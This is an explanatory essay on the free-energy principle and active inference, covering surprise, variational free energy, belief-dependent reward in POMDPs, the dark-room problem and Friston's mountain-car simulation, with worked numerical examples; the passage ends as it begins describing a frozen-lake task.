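# Free-energy and surprise-minimisation accounts of what agents pursue, and why their reward depends on what the agent believes

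## Surprise, free energy and reward: the ideas needed

The free-energy principle is a theory of how living things, and perhaps other systems, maintain themselves. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it in the mid-2000s as an account of the brain and later extended it to any system that keeps its form over time. Its central claim is that such a system behaves as if it were keeping its observations unsurprising, where "surprising" means improbable under the system's own predictive model. Active inference is a family of agent models based on the principle. In these models, perception and action serve the same purpose. The agent fits its beliefs to its observations and acts to make its observations fit its predictions.

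Most theories of decision-making, such as those used in control engineering and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from a numerical reward), start with a given reward function and describe how an agent can collect as much reward as possible. An agent that avoids surprise need not have such a function. What it pursues depends at least partly on its predictions, which may change as it learns. Deciding whether its reward is a different sort of thing from ordinary reward requires exact definitions of both.

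### Surprise under a model

An agent does not see the state of the world directly. It receives observations, o, and has to work back to the hidden states, s, that caused them. For this it uses a generative model, a joint probability distribution over observations and hidden states. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, split it into two parts, the probability of each hidden state beforehand and the probability of each observation given that state:

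p(o, s) = p(o | s) × p(s)

In this literature, the generative process is the way the world actually produces observations. The agent's model and this process share the observations, but they need not share anything else. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* that the agent's internal states may be organised quite differently from the states outside, and differently from one agent to the next.

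Adding up p(o, s) over all the hidden states gives p(o), the probability that the model assigns to the observation. Surprise, also called surprisal, is the negative logarithm of that number:

surprise = −ln p(o)

Surprise is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An observation with probability 1 under the model has a surprise of 0, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. The word "surprise" has misled many readers, and *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) uses "surprisal" to distinguish the quantity from the emotion.

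Suppose a lizard puts a foot on a rock. The hidden state is the morning's weather, sunny or overcast. The lizard's model gives sunny mornings a probability of 0.8 and overcast ones 0.2. In the model, the rock is cool with probability 0.1 after a sunny morning and 0.7 after an overcast one. The lizard finds that the rock is cool. The model gave that a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22, so the surprise is 1.51 nats. A warm rock had a probability of 0.78, so the surprise would have been only 0.25 nats.

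A second lizard on the same rock grew up in a cloudier valley and gives sunny mornings a probability of only 0.3. For this lizard, a cool rock has probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.52, and the surprise falls to 0.65 nats. The rock and its temperature are the same in both cases, so surprise depends on the agent's model as well as the observation. This is also true outside Friston's theory. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) classifies the measures of surprise that earlier researchers had proposed and finds that all of them depend on the agent's belief.

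### Free energy, a bound the agent can compute

The sum is easy to compute for two kinds of weather, but not for realistic models. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) gives the example of a small model with 80 unknown parameters, each of which can take 10 values. Computing p(o) exactly would mean adding 10⁸⁰ terms. An agent that has to keep its surprise low therefore needs a stand-in for surprise that it can compute.

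Variational free energy is that stand-in. Let q(s) be the agent's current belief, a probability for each hidden state. Then

F = Σ q(s) × ln( q(s) / p(o, s) )

where the sum runs over the hidden states. Everything in this formula is available to the agent, since it contains only the agent's belief and the agent's model. To see what F has to do with surprise, rewrite p(o, s) as p(s | o) × p(o), where p(s | o) is the exact posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the observation. The formula then separates into two pieces:

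F = −ln p(o) + D, with D = Σ q(s) × ln( q(s) / p(s | o) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's belief and the exact posterior. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. By Jensen's inequality, an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so −D is at most the logarithm of the posterior's total probability, which is ln 1, or zero. Free energy is surprise plus D, so it is never less than surprise.

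For the first lizard on its cool rock, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.14 / 0.22, or about 0.64, that the morning is overcast. The table gives the free energy for that belief and for three others the lizard might hold.

| Belief that the morning was overcast | Surprise | Divergence D | Free energy F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (no change of mind) | 1.514 | 0.399 | 1.913 |
| 0.50 | 1.514 | 0.039 | 1.553 |
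| 0.64 (exact posterior) | 1.514 | 0 | 1.514 |
| 1.00 (jumping to the conclusion) | 1.514 | 0.452 | 1.966 |

The lizard can lower its free energy from 1.913 to 1.514 nats by revising its belief about the weather, but no further. To lower it more, the lizard can act, for instance by walking to a warm rock, where the surprise is 0.25, or it can learn. If it comes to believe after enough cool mornings that it lives in a cloudy valley, its surprise at the next cool rock will be 0.65, even though the rocks are no warmer.

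An agent often cannot reach the exact posterior because it can only represent beliefs of a convenient shape, such as a bell curve. Its free energy then stays above its surprise, even at the lowest value the agent can reach. De Vries interprets this gap as the cost of inference, and notes that a model with somewhat higher surprise may still have lower free energy if it is easier to reason with.

The name comes from statistical mechanics, where free energy takes the form of an expected energy minus an entropy. F can also be written in this form, but the resemblance is only mathematical. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) explains that the entropy in F is that of the agent's beliefs about the outside world, not that of its own internal states, and that lowering free energy usually moves the two in opposite directions.

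### From staying alive to avoiding surprise

The argument that a living thing should keep its surprise low starts from the fact that it stays alive. A fish that stays alive spends nearly all its time wet, within a narrow band of temperatures, with its blood chemistry inside tight limits. *Generalised free energy and active inference* states more generally that a living creature occupies, with high probability, a small proportion of all possible states.

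A distribution of that shape has low entropy, and entropy is surprise averaged over the long run. Suppose there are 100 possible states. A thing that drifts through all of them equally has an average surprise of ln 100, or 4.61 nats. A creature that divides 96 per cent of its time equally among four of them, and scatters the rest over the other 96, averages 1.68. Which states those four are depends on the creature, and *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* makes the point with a fish and a bird, for which water and air change places. (A dark, silent room might seem ideal for any such creature, to which the usual reply is that a creature built for a livelier world would find the room surprising.)

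The formal version needs stronger premises. De Vries lists three of them:

- The system and its surroundings change under a steady push plus random noise.
- The long-run probability of each state stays constant, although energy keeps flowing through the system.
- A boundary of sensory and control states, called a Markov blanket, stands between inside and outside, so that the two are statistically independent once one knows the state of the boundary.

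Given these, the internal and control states tend to move towards more probable, and so less surprising, configurations. Beliefs enter only if we also interpret each internal state as encoding a distribution q over the states outside. De Vries acknowledges that the dynamics do not force this interpretation. The free-energy principle is therefore now worded carefully, as the claim that, under suitable assumptions, one can describe systems that persist as if they minimise variational free energy.

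The persistence argument and active inference use different probabilities. In the persistence argument, the probability of a state is how often the creature is actually found in it. In an active-inference agent, the probability comes from the agent's generative model, which a programmer wrote or the agent learned, and which may not match the true frequencies. The agent's average surprise equals the entropy of what it actually observes plus the divergence between the true frequencies and its model. A creature with a regular life but a bad model therefore has high average surprise, and an agent can lower its average surprise by improving its model without changing how it lives.

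### Reward, states and beliefs

The standard account of reward comes from the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and it does not depend on earlier history. The agent's task is to choose actions that maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

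In an MDP the agent always knows which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that assumption and adds a set of observations, with the probability of each given the action and the state it led to. The reward function is unchanged. The agent now needs a belief state, b, which assigns a probability to every state of the world. Kaelbling and colleagues show that a correctly computed belief state contains all the useful information from the agent's past. The agent updates b using Bayes' rule after each action and observation.

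Their example is a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal and looks different; the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the robot west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. At first the robot gives each of the three lookalike squares a probability of one third. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for the four squares from west to east. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so the robot is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end.

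### Three ways reward can involve the agent

Suppose someone has installed a charger in the easternmost square, and the robot earns 1 for plugging in there and 0 for trying anywhere else. Its expected reward for trying to plug in is then 0.33 at the start, 0.45 after one move and 0.74 after two. This number depends on belief and changes with every observation. But the reward has not changed at all: plugging in pays 1 in that square and 0 elsewhere, whatever the robot thinks. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, write the relation as

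ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) × r(s, a)

so that the expected reward ρ is an average of fixed rewards r, with the agent's beliefs as the weights. This is an environment-fixed reward that the agent has to estimate. Almost every POMDP works this way, and nobody regards it as strange.

A second arrangement puts the source of reward inside the agent. Active inference usually does so with prior preferences, a probability distribution over outcomes in which the preferred ones have high probability. Sajid and colleagues describe how to convert ordinary utilities into prior preferences by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. If a lizard values warmth at 2 and coolness at 0, its preferences are 0.88 for warm and 0.12 for cool. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.13 and −2.13, which still differ by 2, so the conversion loses only an arbitrary constant. *Active inference on discrete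 state-spaces* (2020) concludes more generally that one can recast any scheme for optimising an objective as surprise minimisation by writing the objective into the agent's preferences.

A salamander on the same rock might have the opposite preferences. Mazzaglia and colleagues treat this as the main contrast with reinforcement learning, where the reward is part of the environment, whereas an active-inference agent would take its preferences into any environment. The contrast is real, but it is about where the reward function is kept. Sajid and colleagues concede that a reward function can be read as a log preference and vice versa, though they add that matching a distribution of outcomes is a different aim from spending all one's time on the best one. The lizard and the salamander have different reward functions, but if the lizard's liking for warmth doesn't change while it learns about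 the weather, its reward is as fixed as the charger is for the robot.

In the remaining case, the reward changes when the agent's beliefs change. Araya-López and colleagues introduced the ρPOMDP, a class of decision problems in which the reward is directly a function of the belief state. They designed it for tasks such as surveillance, where the aim is to know something. An agent looking for a hidden object can learn where it is without ever seeing it, by ruling out every other place. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot reflect that success, because the change is in the agent's knowledge. One reward they proposed is the logarithm of the number of states minus the entropy of the belief, which is higher when the agent is more certain. In nats, the corridor robot would receive 0.29 at the start, 0.44 after one move and 0.63 after two.

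These figures rise much as the expected payment from the charger did, so it is worth having a criterion that tells the two kinds of reward apart. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, supplies one: a reward on beliefs reduces to an ordinary POMDP reward when it is linear in the belief, that is, when it has the averaging form given above. Take just two squares. Under the certainty reward, a robot sure of either square earns ln 2, or 0.69. If the reward were an average of fixed payments, a robot torn evenly between the squares would have to earn 0.69 as well. It earns 0. No assignment of payments to squares could produce that pattern. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, applies the same distinction within active inference and finds that the part of its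 objective that scores preferred outcomes is linear in the belief, while the part that scores information is not. (The objective in question is expected free energy, which Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, prove equivalent to a belief-dependent reward in certain POMDPs.)

An agent may be learning its model as well as forming beliefs about the present state, and a reward computed from that model will change as it learns. In *SMiRL* (2019), which trains agents to seek out unsurprising states, each action changes both the agent's situation and its estimate of which situations are likely. Preferences can be learned too. Sajid and colleagues allow that the reward of an outcome may differ "for the same agent at different points in time", and preferences are no longer fixed once experience changes them. The term "belief-dependent reward"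 applies to all these cases and only these. It does not cover a fixed reward that the agent must estimate, or fixed preferences that are specific to the agent.

### The objection and a test for it

Critics object that a surprise-minimising agent has no reward fixed by its environment. If it scores well whenever its observations match its predictions, it can score better by changing its predictions, without improving its circumstances. Sajid and colleagues describe much the same feature as an advantage, because it spares the designer the hard task of specifying a reward function.

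One can check whether an agent has the feature by holding fixed the state of the world, the action and the observation, changing only the agent's epistemic state, and seeing whether the reward changes. The epistemic state is what the agent currently believes, including its learned model and its uncertainty.

The test must compare rewards, not the agent's estimates of them, or the robot with its charger would count as a case of belief-dependent reward. A change in preferences counts only if the agent's own learning causes it, because changing them from outside amounts to replacing a lizard with a salamander. "The world" must also exclude the agent's beliefs. Araya-López and colleagues observe that one could include the agent's entire history in the state, though this would cause a combinatorial explosion. Every reward would then be a fixed function of the state, and the test could not tell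 any two agents apart.

Suppose the lizard on the cool rock learns that it lives in a cloudy valley, and its probability for a sunny morning drops from 0.8 to 0.3. If it earns 1 for standing on a warm rock and 0 for standing on a cool one, its reward stays at 0. If its reward is the logarithm of a fixed preference for warmth, the reward stays at −2.13. But if its reward is the negative of its surprise, the reward rises from −1.51 to −0.65.

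## The dark room: surprise relative to a model

An agent that acts to keep its surprise low should, it seems, find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing happens in such a room that could surprise it. But people and other animals explore and play, and an animal that stayed in an empty room would starve. So either animals don't minimise surprise, or the room is more surprising to them than it seems.

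The idea is older than the free-energy principle. Klein (2018), in a note to *What do predictive coders want?*, traces it to David Mumford, who wrote in 1992 that the cortex strives for a state of perfect prediction and compared that state to Nirvana. Mumford offered this as an observation, but by 2009 it had become a standard objection. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, report that friends and colleagues invariably raised it on first hearing the theory. They partly agreed, since people do retire to a dark room when they go to bed. But nobody can stay there forever, because the world has no resting point at which a creature can remain as it is. Someone who stayed in bed would eventually reach surprising states such as dehydration or low blood sugar.

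However, hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, as Klein points out in a passage that Sun and Firestone (2020) quote in *The Dark Room Problem*: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". An agent that correctly predicts its own starvation is not surprised by it. The 2009 answer therefore needs a further premise, that the agent's model keeps treating hunger as improbable even when hunger is clearly coming. Friston supplied such a premise in a fuller answer three years later.

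### Two averages

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, staged the dispute as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Chris Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Friston's answer is that the objection runs two quantities together. In the dialogue, s stands for a sensory signal, which the formulas above call o. If f(s) is how often each signal actually arrives, the entropy of the signals is

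H(s) = −Σ f(s) × ln f(s)

This is low wherever the signals are monotonous, whoever is receiving them. Friston writes the other quantity as H(s|m), the average surprise of the same signals under the agent's model m. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* gives it as the long-run average of −ln p(s|m), or

H(s|m) = −Σ f(s) × ln p(s|m)

The frequencies in this formula come from the world, and the probabilities inside the logarithm come from the agent. A dark room reduces H(s) to zero, but it reduces H(s|m) only if the agent's model gives darkness a high probability.

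A cave beetle and a butterfly are in the same dark room at noon. The beetle's model gives darkness at that hour a probability of 0.95, and the butterfly's gives it 0.01. Each model divides the remaining probability equally among nine lit scenes, such as a hedge or a meadow. Outdoors, the nine scenes turn up equally often and it is never dark. The values in the table are in nats.

| Place at noon | H(s) | Beetle's average surprise | Butterfly's average surprise |
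|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0.05 | 4.61 |
| Outdoors | 2.20 | 5.19 | 2.21 |

An agent that minimised the entropy of its signals, H(s), would choose the dark room, and so would the beetle. The butterfly more than halves its average surprise by flying out, although the signals outside are much more varied. Staying in the room would reduce the entropy of the signals to zero, but it would raise the divergence between their true frequencies and the butterfly's model from 0.01 to 4.61 nats.

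Friston compares the dark room to an empty football ground on match day. The scene is simple, but it surprises a spectator who came for the match. He adds that dark-room agents do exist, since some animals have evolved to live in caves. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* suggests the bat as an example. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) call the whole problem a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

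This is a good answer to the simplest form of the objection, because a monotonous place can still be surprising. But the answer depends entirely on the numbers 0.95 and 0.01, so it is only as good as the account of where such numbers come from.

### Thornton's dilemma

Thornton anticipated this. In his example, the players at a football match are all running round the edge of the pitch. A spectator can make sense of the scene by deciding that it is an athletics meeting, but this reduces surprise only relative to the football interpretation the spectator arrived with. Something has to determine which interpretation the agent starts from, and it seems circular to say that surprise reduction does.

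He concludes that the principle faces a dilemma. If the agent has no interpretation, so that its probabilities are just the frequencies of raw signals, it does best to shut out the signals or go to the dullest place available. The principle then makes a substantive prediction, but the behaviour it predicts is very stupid. If the agent may have any interpretation, the dark room is no longer a problem, but the principle then fits every conceivable behaviour and is true by definition.

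To show how much freedom there is, Thornton imagines four camera robots filming in a football stadium. Each minimises surprise and detects the same blob of pink pixels in the top right of its image.

- MIN1 calculates probabilities from the way light falls on solid objects. Pink is a slightly unlikely colour for anything in a stadium, so it moves about to sharpen the edge of the blob and crashes into a barrier.
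- MIN2 goes by the statistics of images made of blobs. One more blob is no surprise, and it does nothing.
- MIN3 expects neighbouring pixels to form a texture. It wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
- MIN4 understands football and elephants. It recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

Clark thought the example overstated the freedom, because if only robots that film well survive to be copied, selection will remove the ones that stare at flags. Friston agreed, and added that for any environment one model has the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a sensible designer would arrive at that model. Clark then asked who chooses the niche in which the robots compete and the period over which to take the average. Friston replied that the job is to keep free energy low over time, and that creatures that do this for longer exist for longer.

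That reply creates a problem for the answer to the dark room. Friston suggests that one could rank the creatures of a wood by their average surprise, which he equates with the entropy of their sensory states over time. If a creature's model is perfect, the divergence is zero and its average surprise equals H(s). A beetle perfectly adapted to total darkness would then score 0 and a butterfly perfectly adapted to the meadow 2.20, so the ranking would favour the creature with the less varied sensory states. Friston's safeguard is that a creature that keeps its entropy low only briefly has a high average in the end. The ranking then depends on survival, which is not quite what evolution selects for. Klein observes that a change in the environment can make an animal sterile without killing it, and that the free-energy principle offers very little account of reproduction.

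### A deliberate tautology

Friston accepted that the principle is true by definition and called the tautology deliberate: "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist." He compared it to the tautology in natural selection, where a creature is here because it is fit and we know it is fit because it is here. In his view, both ideas describe the things that survive, rather than providing a mechanism or a recipe for life.

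When Clark asked whether the hypothesis was a tautology, Friston answered yes and no. He granted that it is a truism that agents which frequent unsurprising states are often in those states. But he argued that the free-energy principle also explains how agents keep to such states. To lower free energy, they have to infer the causes of their sensations, so the principle explains why animals perceive. Thornton could not see how any way of bounding surprise bore on whether reducing it makes a creature live longer. Klein accepts the conclusion about perception and finds it uncontroversial, because Leibniz was probably the last major philosopher to deny that adaptive action needs causal contact with the world.

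The comparison with natural selection helps Friston less than it first appears to. Biologists can explain why a pale moth does badly on dark bark without counting the survivors, because they can describe the moth, the bark and the birds separately. To use the free-energy principle in that way, someone would have to specify the model m before seeing what the agent does. If the only evidence that the butterfly gives darkness a probability of 0.01 is that it leaves dark rooms, the probability does not explain why it leaves.

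Klein's 2018 paper criticises predictive processing, the wider family of theories in which the brain works by reducing errors in its predictions. Klein argues that the available solutions to the dark-room problem within these theories are either empirically inadequate or too demanding to compute. The free-energy principle might escape this objection, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of the world, as a frictionless plane is. Idealisation is acceptable in science, and Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff call one mistake the "literalist fallacy", which they trace to misunderstandings of how scientific realists treat idealised models. Klein's more specific objection is that a tautology can give us a reason to believe that something is so without explaining what caused it, and the dark-room problem is about what causes the animal to leave.

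### Three problems under one name

Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, separates three worries: that minimising surprise means minimising stimulation; that it leaves no room for play, exploration or taking advantage of windfalls; and that the theory rules nothing out. The distinction between H(s) and H(s|m) addresses only the first, and it makes the other two worse because it relies so heavily on the agent's model.

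Sims takes his examples of windfalls from the psychologists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw. He asks whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be a rare state for her, and whether a wolf that finds a glut of deer should eat no more than usual. If the person and the wolf learned their models of the world from experience, those models assign the windfall a low probability, so an agent that avoided improbable states would turn it down.

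Schwartenbeck and colleagues offer a partial reply about variety. Their agent tries to match the spread of outcomes it is likely to meet to the spread it prefers. When it values several outcomes about equally, it therefore tries to visit them all, which may be why people like variety in chocolate bars more than in cars. This doesn't explain the lottery ticket, for which Sims appeals to deeper expectations. The woman may never have expected wealth, but at a deeper level she expects to be fed, and that expectation makes her take the ticket.

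An expectation that deep has to resist contrary evidence. She has been hungry before, perhaps often, and that would have changed an ordinary belief. Sims points out that if the brain merely represents the expectation, nothing explains why it does not update like any other when experience contradicts it. He suggests that some expectations are part of the body. Cyanobacteria photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen by night, two processes that cannot run together, and an internal clock switches between them. On this reading, the clock's rhythm is the prior expectation. Light at an unexpected hour raises the level of phosphate, which resets the clock much as a prediction error would. Even without outside cues, the bacterium's chemistry keeps producing a cycle of about 24 hours.

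The example shows how a body could hold an expectation that experience doesn't erase, but it also makes "expectation" a very broad word. Lundh (2026), reviewing *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, is sympathetic to the theory but doubts that a single cell can have beliefs about what is likely to happen.

### The exchange of 2020

Sun and Firestone reopened the argument by attacking the usual reply, that people do not expect to linger in dark rooms and so find it surprising when they do. They grant that a person who predicts "I don't linger in dark rooms" can reduce prediction error by walking out, but they worry that the same kind of explanation fits any behaviour. By that reasoning, we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, and we give to charity because we predict good deeds.

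Sun and Firestone compare self-prediction with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and make music with nobody there to reward them, and Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so elastic that it explained nothing. Sun and Firestone think the same objection applies to self-prediction.

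In *Controlled Optimism*, one of two replies, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that a working agent has to be optimistic. Its model still expects normal blood sugar during a famine, and the mismatch keeps the agent looking for food. The 2009 answer needed this premise but did not state it. The three also deny that the theory can be made to fit any behaviour. Once a scientist has defined the organism and its niche, and with them the states it initially expects to be in, everything else it does must follow from minimising prediction error in the long run.

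Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, emphasise the long run more. An agent that wants to avoid surprise later has reason to explore and learn now, and active inference expresses this incentive through expected free energy. They concede that this may not explain in detail why people read poetry or ride rollercoasters. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses, not as a hypothesis itself.

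Sun and Firestone's rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describes a "Homeostatic Room", a version of the dark room with a drip of balanced electrolytes, a thermostat, and whatever else the body requires. An agent that optimistically expects only its bodily needs to be met should be happy to stay there forever, but most people would leave. One can add friends and mountain walks to the list of things the agent optimistically expects, but then the list only repeats what we already knew it wanted.

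They also ask whether the long run means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. A terminally ill patient who takes a long-awaited trip has little future surprise left to reduce, and someone who plays a favourite song for the hundredth time learns almost nothing from it. They are willing to treat the principle as a framework, but ask which parts of the mind it is useful for.

Van de Cruys and colleagues offer the right kind of answer, since the account would no longer be circular if one could fix the organism's expectations in advance and derive its behaviour from them. But their letter does not do this for any organism, and the worked cases that Seth and colleagues cite, such as models of eye movements, are far from explaining why anyone would leave the Homeostatic Room. Lundh notes that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats the dark-room objection in a 2024 book. Lundh replies,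 as Friston did, that surprise is always relative to a model, but adds that much about these models remains to be discovered.

### Where the answer puts the reward

If the butterfly's reward at each moment is the negative of its surprise, it receives −4.61 when it arrives in the dark room. In this example it learns by counting, and its probability of 0.01 for darkness is based on having met darkness once in 100 noons. After 100 noons in the room, it has met darkness 101 times in 200, and its reward is −0.68. After 1,900 noons in the room, the count is 1,901 in 2,000 and the reward is −0.05, the same as the beetle's. The world, the action and the observation have not changed, so this reward depends on belief.

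The dark room has also come back, more slowly. A butterfly that got shut in for long enough would have no reason to leave when the door opened. Friston more or less allows for this in the dialogue, where the visitor to the empty football ground is surprised only until he finds an explanation or a new model, and where an agent can compare its surprise under several models and keep the best. (Exchanging one of Thornton's robots for another would not make the same point. That replaces the agent, whereas the butterfly changed by learning.)

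The obvious remedy is to keep the butterfly's expectation fixed. Schwartenbeck and colleagues do this in their model, where the priors that represent the agent's goals do not depend on sensory input. The butterfly now receives −4.61 on the last noon as on the first, and it leaves as soon as it can. It may learn that the room is always dark, but this knowledge no longer makes the darkness more rewarding. This solves the dark-room problem, but the fixed expectation is a prior preference, like the lizard's liking for warmth. The butterfly leaves because it already preferred light when it entered, and "surprise" now means falling short of that preference. Schwartenbeck and colleagues acknowledge this equivalence, writing that the value of a state becomes simply a function of how surprising it is.

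Van de Cruys and colleagues take an intermediate position. In their account, how easily evidence changes an expectation depends on the precision the agent assigns to it. They describe a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics and works to live up to it, until she discovers that she isn't and revises the expectation. A mediocre mark, once a painful prediction error, is now roughly what she expects. If her reward is the negative of her surprise, the same mark has become more rewarding, by an amount that depends on how firmly she held the original belief.

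## A car on a hill and a frozen lake: goals learned as expectations

The usual answer to the dark-room problem works only for an agent that already expects the right things. In a simulation, the designers have to supply those expectations, and in 2009 Friston and colleagues demonstrated one way to do it. They solved the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, without giving the agent any reward. They first used added forces to steer the car to the goal, and the agent riding in it learned to expect such journeys. When they removed those forces, the agent used the engine to make the expected journey happen.

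### The mountain car

The car stands in a valley between two hills and has to park near the top of the one on the right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, because at one point on the slope gravity pulls back as hard as the engine can push. The car has to reverse up the left-hand hill first, away from its goal, and gain speed on the way down.

The designers began with a desired distribution of states, a narrow bell curve over position and velocity centred on the parking place. They then built a training world with the same hills and one extra force, which depended on the car's position and velocity. They adjusted the formula for this force until the car's long-run distribution of states diverged as little as possible from the desired one. The extra force had the same limit as the engine, so it was also too weak to push the car straight up the slope. In the training world, the car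 first moved away from the parking place and then climbed to it.

The agent watched this for 16 trials with its own action switched off. On each trial, a random push moved the car and the training forces brought it back to the parking place. The agent received slightly noisy readings of position and velocity. It started with the correct form of the equations of motion and had to learn their parameters. Its model contained no term for action. By the end, the learned parameters roughly matched those the designers had used, so the agent in effect expected a car anywhere in this landscape to end up at the parking place.

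Friston and colleagues then put the agent in the ordinary world, with the extra force gone and the engine on. The agent expected the car to start moving left. It wasn't, so the engine pushed it left until it matched the expectation. The engine reproduced the whole journey this way. At the top it kept pushing gently, because the car would otherwise have rolled back down. A simulated wind made almost no difference, because the agent did not expect it and the engine cancelled it.

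The method does not require the expected journey to be useful. In an earlier demonstration in the same paper, the agent's model predicted that the agent would travel along a Lorenz attractor, a chaotic, looping path. In the agent's world, anything left alone came to rest, but the agent drove itself round the loops and kept to them when an outside force pushed it.

### What became of the reward

In optimal control theory, a value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state onwards, and a good policy moves towards states of higher value. Friston and colleagues compare the equation for such a policy with their own and conclude that value is negative free energy. Valuable states are therefore unsurprising, and rewards are "just sensory states that are visited frequently". In their account of punishment, a foot-shock is an unpredicted stimulus that lowers the precision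 of an animal's predictions, so the animal never learns to expect the behaviour that the experimenter wants to prevent.

Suppose two copies of the untrained agent watch different worlds. One watches the training world, and the other watches the ordinary hills, where cars roll to the bottom and stay there. Afterwards both are at the parking place, with the same readings and the same push from the engine. The first agent has low free energy there, and the second has high. If value is negative free energy, the parking place is valuable to the first agent and not to the second, solely because they have learned different things. This reward therefore depends on belief, by the test set out earlier.

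During the trial in the ordinary world, though, Friston and colleagues stopped all further perceptual learning, so the agent's expectations about motion could not change. They remark that it would have been interesting to let the agent adapt. An agent can remove a prediction error either by acting or by revising its model, and this agent could only act. Had it gone on learning, it might have discovered that no force in this world carries cars uphill, and it would then have had no reason to climb. Stopping the learning turned the agent's belief into a preference, as a fixed expectation did for the butterfly in the dark room.

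The goal might not have faded. The model has no term for action, so the agent cannot tell motion caused by the engine from motion caused by the landscape. An agent that drives confidently keeps producing the journeys it expects, and it treats each successful climb as further evidence that cars in this valley go to the top, just as it would treat a failed climb as evidence that they don't. A goal of this kind could therefore persist or fade, depending on how firmly the agent held it at the start.

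### Losing confidence, losing the goal

Precision is how firmly the agent holds an expectation, and Friston and colleagues tested the effect of lowering it. At first the car rocked cautiously back and forth until it had more than enough momentum, and then climbed. At a lower precision it wavered at the bottom of the valley, and at the lowest it stopped resisting gravity and no longer tried to climb. They suggest that dopamine may encode this kind of precision in the brain, which would help explain why people with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, have difficulty starting movements.

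A simplified example shows why doubt has this effect. An agent expects the car to be moving at a speed of 1, but the speedometer reads 0. The agent's best estimate of the speed is the average of the two, weighted by their precisions, and the engine pushes in proportion to the gap between that estimate and the reading. In the table, the speedometer's precision is always 1, and the last column gives the surprise at a reading of 0 minus the surprise at a reading of 1.

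| Precision of the expectation | Estimated speed (the gap left for the engine) | Extra surprise at standing still, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The doubtful agent largely accepts that the car is standing still, so little is left for the engine to correct. It also loses less by standing still. If reward is negative surprise, it loses only 0.05 nats, while the confident agent loses 0.45 with the same car, hill and reading. In the simulation the experimenters lowered the precision by hand, which by the strict terms of the test amounts to replacing the agent. But the agent's model can also learn the precision, so experience could have the same effect.

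An ordinary reward does not depend on what the agent believes. The corridor robot may be very unsure where its charger is, and may take a different route because of that, but it still gets a reward of 1 for plugging in. With the mountain car, the same belief guides the agent to the goal and makes it a goal, so an agent that comes to doubt the belief has less reason to move.

### Who wanted the car on the hill

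Friston and colleagues raise the objection that they had arguably done all the hard work themselves, because the training world they built already contains the best policy for reaching the states they wanted. They accept that this may be true, but reply that the agent only has to optimise its perceptual model, never a policy, and that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". They add that in nature there is no desired distribution, and the only desirable states are those that a creature can frequent.

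Friston and his co-authors are right about the agent, but its goal still came from outside it. The desired distribution served the same purpose as a reward function, except that the designers used it to shape what the agent saw instead of rewarding the agent for arriving. Because the training forces stayed within the engine's limit, the agent was also shown that it should back up first, which a reinforcement learner would have to discover for itself. Friston and his co-authors stress that they solved the problem in a handful of trials, but that count leaves out the search for suitable training forces. The simulation does show that an agent can carry out a goal it holds only as an expectation about how things move, but not how an agent could acquire a sensible goal without someone arranging its training.

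### The frozen lake

Sajid and colleagues looked at that problem in a much smaller world, a lake of three squares by three. The agent starts in the top left corner and looks for a Frisbee, which is in either the right-hand square of the middle row or the middle square of the bottom row. The other of those two squares has a hole in the ice. An episode ends when the agent reaches the Frisbee or the hole, or after 15 steps, and it scores 100 if the agent has found the Frisbee.

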